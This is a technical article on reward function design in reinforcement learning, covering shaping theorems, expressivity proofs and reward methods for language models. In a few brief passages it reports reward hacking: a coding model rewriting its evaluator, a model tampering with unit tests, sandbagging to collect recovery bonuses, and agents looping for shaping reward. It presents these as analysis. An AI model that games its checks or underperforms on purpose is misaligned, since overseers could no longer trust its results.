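# Specifying reward functions for complex tasks, and what a single number leaves out

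## Reward functions and what designers ask of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings larger totals. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Designers use it to set the agent's goal, and the learning algorithm optimises nothing else. The rule for a board game can fit on one line, but for a household robot, or a language model that has to write good software, nobody has managed to write a rule that ranks every possible behaviour as its designer would. Researchers disagree about why. Some argue that a single number cannot represent everything people mean by a goal. Others think a single number is enough, but that people choose it badly or compute it from too little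 information.

### The basic terms

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, such as the position of the pieces on a board or the text of a conversation. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step just taken. This reward is *scalar* because it is a single number and *Markov* because it depends only on the current step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, give a practical reason for the Markov restriction: the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that rewards defined over whole histories make a poor target for learning.

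Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

At γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 that arrives on the eighth step adds 10 × 0.95⁷ to the return, or about 6.98. The value of a state under a policy is the average return the agent gets if it starts there and follows that policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

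*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the environment from the task. The environment consists of the states, the actions and the laws that connect them. The task adds a reward function, a starting point, a discount factor and a stopping condition. One maze can therefore host many tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding the traps. A robot's designer has to specify the task but cannot choose the laws of physics.

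### The reward hypothesis and the textbook advice

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives. Much of the field takes this for granted, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the implicit assumptions that researchers ought to relax. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out axioms that a person's preferences must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold. Even where it holds, it guarantees only that a suitable reward function exists, and designers still have to find it.

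The textbook advice is to reward the outcome you want and let the agent work out how to achieve it. A chess program should get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, including captures. An agent rewarded for captures may learn to take pieces and lose the game. Similarly, one well-known boat-racing agent circled to collect points and never finished the race.

Rewards for final success can be hard to learn from because they are usually sparse, meaning that they are zero on nearly every step. An agent that has never succeeded has nothing to learn from, and when an agent does succeed, it is hard to determine which of its hundreds of actions led to success. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps, for example in proportion to the distance covered towards a target.

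*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) compares how the designers of some well-known game-playing systems chose their reward functions. DeepMind's Go program used the textbook reward of zero on every move, then +1 or −1 at the end. (The designers still had to choose a rule set, since Go rule sets can give different winners in rare positions.) OpenAI's team for the video game Dota 2 used a weighted sum of many signals from the game, with weights set by people who knew it well. When they tried rewarding only wins and losses, training ran an order of magnitude slower and stalled for a while in the middle. Sony's designers rewarded their Gran Turismo racing agent for progress along the track and penalized it for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing grip. When they rewarded progress alone, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it, which earned plenty of reward at no risk of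 a crash. The designers then added a reward for overtaking.

A shaping reward is an extra reward that guides learning rather than defining the goal. A penalty is a negative term that a designer adds by hand to discourage some behaviour. Both encode a guess about *how* to succeed, which the textbook warns against. The Dota and Gran Turismo teams accepted that risk because learning from the goal alone was too slow or, in the racing case, because their first version of the goal was incomplete. They could also watch the result and adjust the rewards, as they did repeatedly in Mathewson's account of both projects.

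### Where rewards come from today

Mathewson writes that rewards have so far always come from people. People supply them in different ways, the oldest of which is writing code. In the classic exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a few lines of code reward the agent for each moment the pole stays up. *Reward Engine* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that language models can now write such code and revise it based on training results.

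For language models that solve mathematical problems or write programs, the most common alternative is an automatic check. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the basic form, in which a deterministic checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The checker can be a suite of unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), rewards from running the code are still the dominant type in software work. These rewards match what the designer wants, since code that fails its tests is useless, but they are often sparse. *Beyond Binary* (2026) notes that pass-or-fail results give the learner little information, while learned scores give feedback more often but match correctness less well.

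A checkable reward is safe only to the extent that the check is protected from the agent. *Controllable AI* (2026) discusses a coding task, scored by running the program, in which the model was able to rewrite the evaluator. *Soft-SVeRL* also describes checkable rewards as reliable and "not directly manipulable by the policy", which is too generous as a general statement.

Many tasks, such as ethical deliberation and commonsense reasoning, have no answer key, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a fabricated but plausible step looks just like a valid one from the text alone. For such tasks, designers use a reward model, which Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) define in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* as a model of human preferences that serves as the reward function. Typically, people compare pairs of outputs,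 a network learns to predict their choices, and its prediction becomes the reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training language models on a small budget, distinguishes this kind of learned judge from a program that judges outputs.

In a recent variant, a language model judges each answer against a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which every prompt has a list of weighted criteria. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria on which the answer did well divided by the total weight. (An answer does well on a negative criterion by avoiding the fault it describes.) Suppose a rubric has weights of 3 for accuracy, 2 for completeness and 1 for clarity. An answer that is accurate but incomplete and unclear scores 3/6, and so does one that is complete and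 clear but inaccurate. In both cases the learner receives only the 0.5, not the judge's verdict on each criterion.

Designers also mix these sources. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict how a digital environment will respond to an agent. Its reward combines a judge's scores along five dimensions with a rule-based check, at a ratio of nine to one. The check's stated purpose is to anchor the judge's more open-ended scores and so limit reward hacking, which is behaviour that gains reward without doing what the designer intended.

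All of these are proxy rewards. The true reward would rank behaviour exactly as the designer does, but for complex tasks it is usually not written down, and training uses the proxy instead. The two can diverge without any obvious warning. In one of Verma's runs, the proxy reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### A wrong reward and a failure to learn

Unwanted behavior from an agent does not prove that its reward was wrong, as a small example from a teaching tool shows. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) uses a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in one corner, and the goal is in the opposite corner, eight steps away. Two pits lie four steps from the start. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +10, and entering a pit or reaching the goal ends the episode. Every other step gives −0.1. The reward for entering a pit is normally −10, but students can change it and see what happens.

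The discount factor is 0.95. Walking to the goal means seven steps at −0.1 followed by +10, for a discounted return of 6.38. Walking to a pit means three steps at −0.1 followed by the pit reward R, for a discounted return of 0.857R − 0.285. The two returns are equal at R = 7.774, and jumping into the pit is the optimal policy when R is higher than that.

| Pit reward | Return from the pit | Return from the goal | Optimal policy | What the trained agent does |
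|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8.86 | 6.38 | Goal | Goal |
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit, in 10 of 10 runs |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit, in 10 of 10 runs |

At +20, the agent has perfectly learned the wrong task. Nobody wants it in the pit, but the reward as written makes the pit the best place to be, so more training would only reinforce the habit.

At +5, the goal is still worth more than a pit under the written reward, but the agent ends up in a pit because of how it learns. It keeps a table with an estimated return for each action in each cell. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next cell. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability 0.3 it takes a random one. The pits are close to the start, so the agent finds one early, and from then on the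 actions leading to it have the highest estimates. Falling in ends the episode, so the agent hardly ever gets far enough to discover the goal, and the goal's higher value never spreads back through the table. In Jueng's runs of 600 episodes, every training episode ended in a pit. The natural remedy is more exploration, but that would not help the agent at +20.

The two agents look the same from the outside. Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking, and corrected the mistake only by computing the optimal policy and comparing it with the learned one.

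The threshold also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.5, the same calculation gives a value of about −0.12 for walking to the goal and about 0.45 for a +5 pit. The pit is now optimal, so an agent that ends up there reflects a badly specified task rather than a learning failure. A designer who treats γ as a technical setting, separate from the objective, can change the objective without noticing.

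In a world with 25 cells, a computer can find the optimal policy almost instantly. Nobody can compute it for a language model or a robot in a kitchen, so many reports of misbehaving agents are hard to interpret. Designers can often run a weaker test, which is to produce one example of the wanted behaviour and score it with the written reward. If the example scores higher than what the agent does, the agent has failed to optimise its reward, though other things may also be wrong. If it scores lower, the reward ranks the unwanted behaviour above that example. In the +5 world, scoring a single eight-step walk to the goal would have shown which was the case.

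### Three alleged losses and three possible culprits

Critics of scalar reward say that it loses three things. The first is the structure of a goal. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward ranks exactly the four acceptable policies above all the others. The second is how an outcome was caused. A set of unit tests may pass because the program works or because the model tampered with the tests, and a reward that depends only on the result is the same in both cases. The third is how people's preferences change over time. *Controllable AI* notes that a reward learned from past preferences can become outdated.

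The use of a single number may not explain all these problems. There are at least three possible causes: the reward is only one number, the function has too little information about what happened, or the designer wrote down the wrong thing. The grid example suggests missing information, because a scalar penalty for turning would work if the state also recorded the agent's previous move. The tampered tests suggest the same, since a function that could detect the tampering could subtract for it.

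The +20 reward for the pit is entirely the designer's error. The reward function had full information about the agent's location, and a single number was enough to express the intended task, as it had been when the pit's reward was −10. Even if the agent had received separate numbers for goals and pits, the designer would still have had to decide how much a pit is worth.

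## Theory: when an added reward leaves the task unchanged

Shaping rewards like those the Dota 2 and Gran Turismo teams used can speed up learning, but the agent may learn to collect the extra reward instead of pursuing the goal. For one family of extra rewards, an agent that has learned the optimal policy cannot do this, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

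Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. An agent that can barely stay upright will almost never reach such a goal by accident, so they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) course slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

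A corridor is enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose the goal is three steps away and worth 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the designer adds a bonus of +1 for each step closer and nothing for a step back. An agent that steps forward and back forever earns

1 + 0 + 0.9² + 0 + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

while an agent that walks to the goal earns

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × (1 + 1) = 3.52.

Without the bonus, finishing is worth 0.81 and looping is worth nothing. With the bonus, looping right next to the goal is worth 5.74, even more than looping at the start. The problem is that the designer didn't subtract anything for a step back. The reward function had enough information to distinguish a step back from a step forward, and using a single number for the reward didn't cause the problem either.

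A shaping reward can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. This failure is harder to spot than circling, because a designer who watches only the learning curve will think the shaping helped. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem and found shaping in 13 of the 19 driving papers it reviewed.

### Potentials and the telescoping proof

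In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a remedy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough guess at how good it is to be there. Minus the distance to the goal is a common choice. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding this reward does not change which policies are optimal, whatever Φ the designer picks.

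To see why, add up the shaping rewards over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting as usual:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to every potential in between, and only the two ends survive. For an episode that stops in state s_N after N steps, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the result as

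shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the episode starts in s₀. The other term shrinks to zero if the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer has to set the final state's potential to zero to remove the term. Every policy's return from s₀ then shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies stays the same.

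In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. The start has potential −3, so shaping should add exactly 3 to every policy's return. The three steps to the goal now earn 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 in shaping reward, and a step back from distance 2 to distance 3 loses 0.7. Finishing earns 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × (1.0 + 1) = 3.81. Looping earns 1.2 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.57 per lap, or 0.57/0.19 = 3.00 in total.

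| Behaviour | Goal reward only | +1 per step closer | Potential = −distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.81 | 3.52 | 3.81 |
| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 5.26 | 3.00 |

The γ in the formula has to be the one the agent uses for its return. If a designer instead keeps the original bonus and subtracts 1 for each step back, looping earns 0.53 and finishing still earns 3.52, which is the right order in this corridor. But this change adds 0.53 to the return from looping and 2.71 to the return from finishing, and when the additions are unequal, there is no general guarantee that the order is preserved.

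### The converse, and how episodes end

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes the optimal policy in some environment. As Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, only potential-based shaping is safe when the designer assumes nothing about the rewards and transitions.

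Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task. In the corridor, walking to the goal remains optimal with any bonus below about 0.27 per step closer. However, calculating that threshold requires knowing the discount factor, the layout and the value of the goal, and a designer who knows these has little need for shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

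It is easy to overlook the condition that final states must have a potential of zero, and Grześ gives an example where violating it changes the agent's behavior. An agent can end the episode in either of two states. One is worth 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other is worth nothing and has a potential of 1,000. At γ = 0.9, the agent earns 900 for entering the worthless state and 109 for entering the good one, so it goes to the worthless one. Most training runs cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps, and whatever state the agent is in at the cutoff counts as final for that episode, so it also needs a potential of zero.

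Setting the goal's potential to zero can make the reward for reaching the goal negative. In the corridor, Φ = 3 − distance ranks the states as before but with positive numbers. With the goal's potential set to zero as required, the first two steps earn 0.9 and 0.8. The last step earns the goal reward of 1 but gives up a potential of 2, for a total of −1. The discounted sum is 0.81, as the theorem requires, and walking to the goal is still optimal, but an agent that has only just started learning is punished when it arrives.

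### Wrong rewards keep their optimum too

The theorem guarantees that adding a potential-based reward preserves the optimal policies of whatever reward the designer started with. In the grid with two pits, a good potential might have led the agent past the +5 pit to the goal, but it could not have helped with the +20 pit. Any potential changes the returns from the pit and the goal by the same amount, so the pit's return remains higher.

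In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a cleaning robot on a deliberately flawed proxy reward. The reward came from a sensor that counted cells not showing dirt, so the robot could raise the count by putting a rug over the dirt. Osei used potential-based shaping to help the robot find the dirt and the bin, because this kind of shaping would not add another flaw. The trained robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor but delivered no dirt. Potential-based shaping cannot correct a flaw already in the reward, so the robot needed a different reward.

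### Before training is finished

The guarantee is about optimal policies, and real training stops well short of them. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows how shaping affects learning before that point by comparing two agents that learn from a table of estimated returns (Q-values), like the one in the pit grid. One agent receives the shaping rewards, while the other instead starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s. If the two have the same experiences, they change their estimates by the same amount at every step, because the Φ terms that reach the first agent through its reward are already in the second agent's estimates. They also choose actions in the same way, because the second agent's estimates in any given state are all higher by the same Φ(s), and the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences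 between estimates.

So for this kind of learner, a potential is just a first guess at the value of each state. Enough experience will correct a bad guess, but Wiewiora warns that if the guesses are too low, the time to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

An agent can learn slowly even when Φ is the true value of each state under the optimal policy. Müller and Kudenko tested this choice of Φ on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. It gives every correct action a shaped reward of exactly zero and every mistake a negative one, which should make learning trivial. An agent whose estimates started at 0.01 did learn fast, but agents whose estimates started at −1 or +1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Starting from −1, a poor action tried early soon has a higher estimate than the untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating it. Starting from +1,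 the estimate for every action falls once the agent tries it, so the agent has to work through all of them, often several times.

The individual rewards can also have the wrong sign. With Φ = −distance and γ = 0.9, a step away from the goal earns a positive shaping reward when the goal is more than nine steps away. A step towards the goal earns more, and the total discounted rewards still rank policies correctly, but an agent that has tried only the wrong step has been rewarded for it. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential produces some errors of this kind when the change in potential is small.

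They then tested deep Q-networks, which replace the table of estimates with a neural network. They shifted the potential of every non-final state by a constant, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged but alters the rewards the agent sees early on. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced, it learned faster than without shaping when the shift lowered the per-step reward or left it unchanged. When the shift raised the per-step reward, the agent's score stayed close to zero, probably because the final state's potential remains zero. At γ = 0.99, raising every step's reward by 1 means lowering the potentials by 100, so an agent that drops the pole collects about 100 at once. In Mountain Car, where the agent loses 1 per step until it gets a car up a hill, only two of the shifts they tried solved the task reliably within the training budget.

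### Potentials that change during training

A designer rarely knows a good potential in advance, so many systems learn one as they go. One might expect this to break the proof, since the reward keeps moving. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that it need not. The condition is that the shaping reward uses each state's potential as it stood when the agent arrived there:

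F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The agent then gives up the same potential when it leaves a state as it received when it entered, so the sum telescopes as before. The potential does not have to converge, and Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated the result with random potentials that never did. Wiewiora's equivalence fails in this setting because no initial guess can account for later changes in the potential.

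*Length Value Model* (2026), which uses a prediction of an answer's remaining length as a potential, seems to disagree. It warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. Both can be right, because the result depends on when the potential changes. The terms still cancel if it changes only between complete episodes, but not if a state's potential is 2 when the agent arrives and 5 when it leaves, and the program uses the new figure.

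*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the 2012 result. A model that interprets images supplies the potential and keeps improving it throughout training. The model's mistakes cannot change the optimal policy, but they can still slow training, as in Müller and Kudenko's experiments.

### Step-by-step rewards for language models

The pass-or-fail checks used to train language models give no credit for individual steps of a solution, but potentials can add it. The state is the text so far, and a natural potential is the chance of reaching a correct answer from that text.

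Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, estimate that chance directly. They split a solution to a mathematics problem into segments, make the model answer several times from each break point, and take the fraction of correct answers as Φ. A segment then earns credit for the rise in Φ, on top of the reward for the final answer. Ai and colleagues give up strict invariance because the original reward ignores the length of an answer. In place of a fixed γ they use a factor that falls from 1 towards 0.9 as a segment gets longer. A long segment that leaves the success rate unchanged at 0.8 loses 0.08, while one that leaves it at 0.1 loses only 0.01, so the penalty for length is largest when the model is already likely to succeed. They prove the weaker property that correct solutions always score above incorrect ones if the shaping has a weight below 0.5 (they used 0.3).

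Across three small models and five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was about 3 points higher and solutions were about 30% shorter than with GRPO, a standard method that here rewarded only the final answer. As in the pit example, changing the discount changed the objective. With a discount factor of 0.7, the model cut its reasoning short to limit the discounting, and its performance collapsed.

They also criticise an earlier method that credits each segment with the final result minus the success rate at the segment's start. They think this encourages "sandbagging", where a model learns to enter positions with little chance of success because recovering from them earns a large bonus. Their evidence is that drops in the success rate between segments spiked late in training under the earlier method and declined steadily under theirs. This is consistent with sandbagging, but a model that had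 merely become erratic would produce the same spikes.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, apply the idea to a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. The training program extracts a provisional answer just before the model uses the tool and another afterwards. It scores each answer +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and the credit for using the tool is the second score minus the first. A model cannot gain by writing its conclusion down early, since that raises both scores. But this credit is only one term of the telescoping sum. A model that starts with a wrong answer and corrects it gets 2, while one that was right all along gets 0. The full sum would also include a penalty for the wrong start. Their model averaged 68.1% over twelve benchmarks, against 63.7% for the best comparable model, though that result reflects the whole method and not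 just this reward.

For models that search for information over several turns, Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, define the potential as the likelihood that a second, "teacher" model assigns to the correct answer, given what the search has found. They report that, for a model with 7 billion parameters, this produced 11.8% more exactly correct answers than training with PPO, a standard method. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) needs no answer key because it groups final answers by meaning and treats the groups as possible outcomes. Other work borrows the form of the theorem without its guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which trains models to write computer-checked proofs, calls potential-based shaping a "normative model" of what good credit for a step would look like.

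Language models also write reward functions, and these usually have no such structure. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which route the agent prefers, and a bonus on every step can teach it to put off finishing. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that any system using a language model's feedback should either turn that feedback into a potential or explicitly justify not doing so.

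That advice is sound when the feedback is a hint about how to reach a goal that another reward already defines. It would be a mistake to apply it to the rubric judges and reward models described earlier, because only their scores define the goal. If such a score were turned into a potential, it would cancel out of the return, and the optimal policy would no longer depend on it.

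## Theory: which goals a single number per step can express

Potential-based shaping keeps the optimal policies of the original reward, which helps only if that reward defines the right goal. For some goals, such as always moving in the same direction across a grid, no such reward exists. Several theorems describe which goals these are. Adding a little memory to the state makes some of them expressible, but not all.

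### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who can convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, only through a reward function. Whether she can do this depends on how "task" is defined. Defining a task by its best behaviour alone leaves too much out. On a grid with a goal and a fire, for example, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start, though Alice surely prefers the one that stays put.

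They therefore consider three kinds of task:

- A set of acceptable policies. Every policy in the set must have a higher value than every policy outside it.
- An ordering of policies. Alice might pick out some great policies, some good ones and some to avoid. The ordering can be partial, so she does not have to rank every pair.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a subgoal in under twenty.

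A reward function expresses a task if the policies' values from the starting state, or the trajectories' returns, are consistent with the task. The environment is finite and fixed, including its states and discount factor. Policies are deterministic, and the reward must be Markov.

### The theorem and a short proof

The main theorem is that, for each of the three kinds of task, some environments have a task of that kind that no Markov reward function can express. The theorem does not imply that every environment has such a task.

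A world with two states is enough to prove it. The agent starts in state 1, and either of its two actions, a and b, moves it to the other state. The task is to take the same action in both states. The four deterministic policies are aa, bb, ab and ba, where the first letter is the action in state 1 and the second is the action in state 2. Only aa and bb are acceptable.

The agent is in state 1 on the first, third and fifth steps and so on, whatever it does. Let X(a) be the total discounted reward from taking action a on all those steps, and let Y(a) be the total from taking a on all the steps in between. Define X(b) and Y(b) in the same way. The values of the policies are then

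V(aa) = X(a) + Y(a)  and  V(bb) = X(b) + Y(b)

V(ab) = X(a) + Y(b)  and  V(ba) = X(b) + Y(a)

Both pairs add up to the same total, X(a) + X(b) + Y(a) + Y(b). If aa and bb were each better than both ab and ba, their sum would have to be larger. So no choice of rewards works. The same sums rule out the corresponding ordering of policies and the corresponding ordering of two-step trajectories. (Abel and colleagues use the mirror-image task of taking a different action in each state.)

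The result also depends on how strictly Alice treats the acceptable policies. Suppose she accepts every policy except bb. If aa, ab and ba must all be equally good, the sums make bb equally good too, and the task is impossible. If she allows the acceptable policies to differ in value, she can reward a more than b in both states.

No reward function can express the same-action task, even if we change the discount factor or the way the actions move the agent. By a standard result, an agent whose policy is not optimal can always improve it by changing its action in just one state. So if a reward function expressed the task, Alice could get from any acceptable policy to the best one by changing one action at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. But aa and bb differ in both states, so every route between them passes through ab or ba, which are unacceptable.

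For some of the inexpressible tasks, this limitation is harmless. One of the paper's examples specifies what the agent should do in a state that it never reaches. No reward can distinguish policies that differ only in that state, but designers don't need one that does, because the policies behave identically in practice.

Abel and colleagues also estimated how common inexpressible tasks are in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a reward could express each one. In nearly all settings, some sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. People seldom want a random set of policies, so we can't infer from this how often designers will run into the problem.

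### Testing whether a reward exists

For any finite environment and any task of these three kinds, an algorithm can find a suitable reward or show that none exists. It calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The rewards are the unknowns, and a requirement such as "policy 1 must beat policy 2" becomes a linear inequality in them. The algorithm then uses linear programming to find the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin. If the widest possible margin is zero, no reward expresses the task.

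When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare them with the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because any chain of improvements from an unacceptable policy to the best one has to pass through one of these policies.

The running time is polynomial, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. But the input includes the description of the task, which can be enormous. A grid of 25 cells with four actions has 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic policies. The algorithm also requires an exact model of the environment and must allow any real number as a reward. If Alice may choose only from a finite list of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Another theorem shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no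 single reward that works in all of them, so Alice has to know which environment Bob will face.

All these difficulties disappear if a task is defined only as one deterministic policy that should be optimal. Alice can give a reward of 1 whenever Bob takes the action that the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point this out but reject the definition because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might find. Their negative results use this stronger requirement.

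The stronger requirement suits complex tasks better, because a designer can usually say only that one behaviour is better than another. A designer who could write out the optimal policy in advance would not need to train an agent.

### The five axioms

Bowling and colleagues start from a person's preferences between histories (records of what the agent observes and does) and between lotteries over histories. These preferences are defined without reference to any particular environment. They take four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on rational choice under uncertainty and add a fifth. In the list, A, B and C are lotteries.

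1. *Completeness.* The person prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity.* Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. *Independence.* Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, if they get C otherwise in both cases.
4. *Continuity.* If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
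5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same step t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t). This factor is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

An airport queue shows how the fifth axiom works. Suppose a person values a good trip at 10 and a dull one at 2, and queueing has a reward of −1 and a factor of 0.9. Queueing before the good trip is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and queueing before the dull one is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. The queue multiplies the gap between the trips by 0.9, from 8 to 7.2. If the factor were 1, the gap would stay at 8, and a person whose trip is decided by a coin toss would not care which trip had the queue before it, even though one trip is much better.

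The first four axioms guarantee that some utility function u assigns a number to every history, and that the person prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. All five hold if and only if this function has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where h is the rest of the history. This is a Markov reward r with a discount factor that can vary from step to step. The discount factor comes out of the preferences along with the reward, which fits the pit example, where changing γ changed the task.

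The same-action task violates the fifth axiom. Alice wants the next action to be a if the last one was a, and b if it was b. An earlier step can weaken or erase a preference between two continuations but cannot reverse it, because γ(t) is never negative.

### Limits on averages

Other goals violate the older axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that independence and continuity can both fail when a designer wants to maximise one total while keeping the average of another within a limit.

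Suppose a delivery robot has three options each day. Driving fast delivers 10 parcels and causes 2 units of damage, driving carefully delivers 4 and causes 1, and staying parked does neither. The owner wants as many parcels as possible with average damage of at most 1, and so prefers careful driving to fast driving, which exceeds the limit. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the depot is closed and the robot stays parked, whichever option the owner picks. Fast driving now averages 5 parcels and 1 unit of damage, while careful driving averages 2 parcels and half a unit. Fast driving is within the limit and delivers more, so the owner now prefers it, a reversal that independence forbids.

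When the depot is always open, the owner's best plan is to drive fast on a random half of the days and park on the others. No single reward can make this the only optimal plan. If the reward is the number of parcels minus 5 for each unit of damage, fast driving and parking both earn 0, so the random plan is optimal, but so is driving fast every day. With a smaller penalty for damage, the best plan is to drive fast every day, and with a larger one, it is to park every day.

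Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that the needs of living things have this form. An animal has to keep its temperature and acidity within survivable bounds rather than maximise them. They concede that having many drives does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis, since a fixed formula can combine them into one number. Their argument works for an animal that keeps its *average* risk below a set level. But a lethal limit applies to what actually happens to the animal, and a reward that heavily penalises crossing it satisfies independence.

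They also argue that completeness fails because evolution produces species in different niches that nobody can rank against each other. That may be true of evolution, but a designer choosing between two behaviours of one robot is in a different position. Completeness fails for the designer only if they cannot compare the two behaviours, and judging them equally good counts as comparing them.

### Several objectives and the missing compromise

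Designers often want several things at once, such as a taxi ride that is both quick and comfortable. Skalse and Abate study agents with a separate reward for each objective and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on all of them. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards also does.

A single Markov reward cannot express many natural rules for combining objectives. One rule gives strict priority to safety and uses speed only to break ties. Another ranks policies by their worst score on any objective. A third counts how many objectives reach a threshold, and a fourth maximises one objective once another has reached its threshold. Skalse and Abate prove the result for all four, except in degenerate cases such as when the same objective always has the worst score. They compare their theorem to John Harsanyi's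 1955 result in welfare economics. Harsanyi showed that if a group is indifferent whenever all its members are, and everyone maximises expected utility, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

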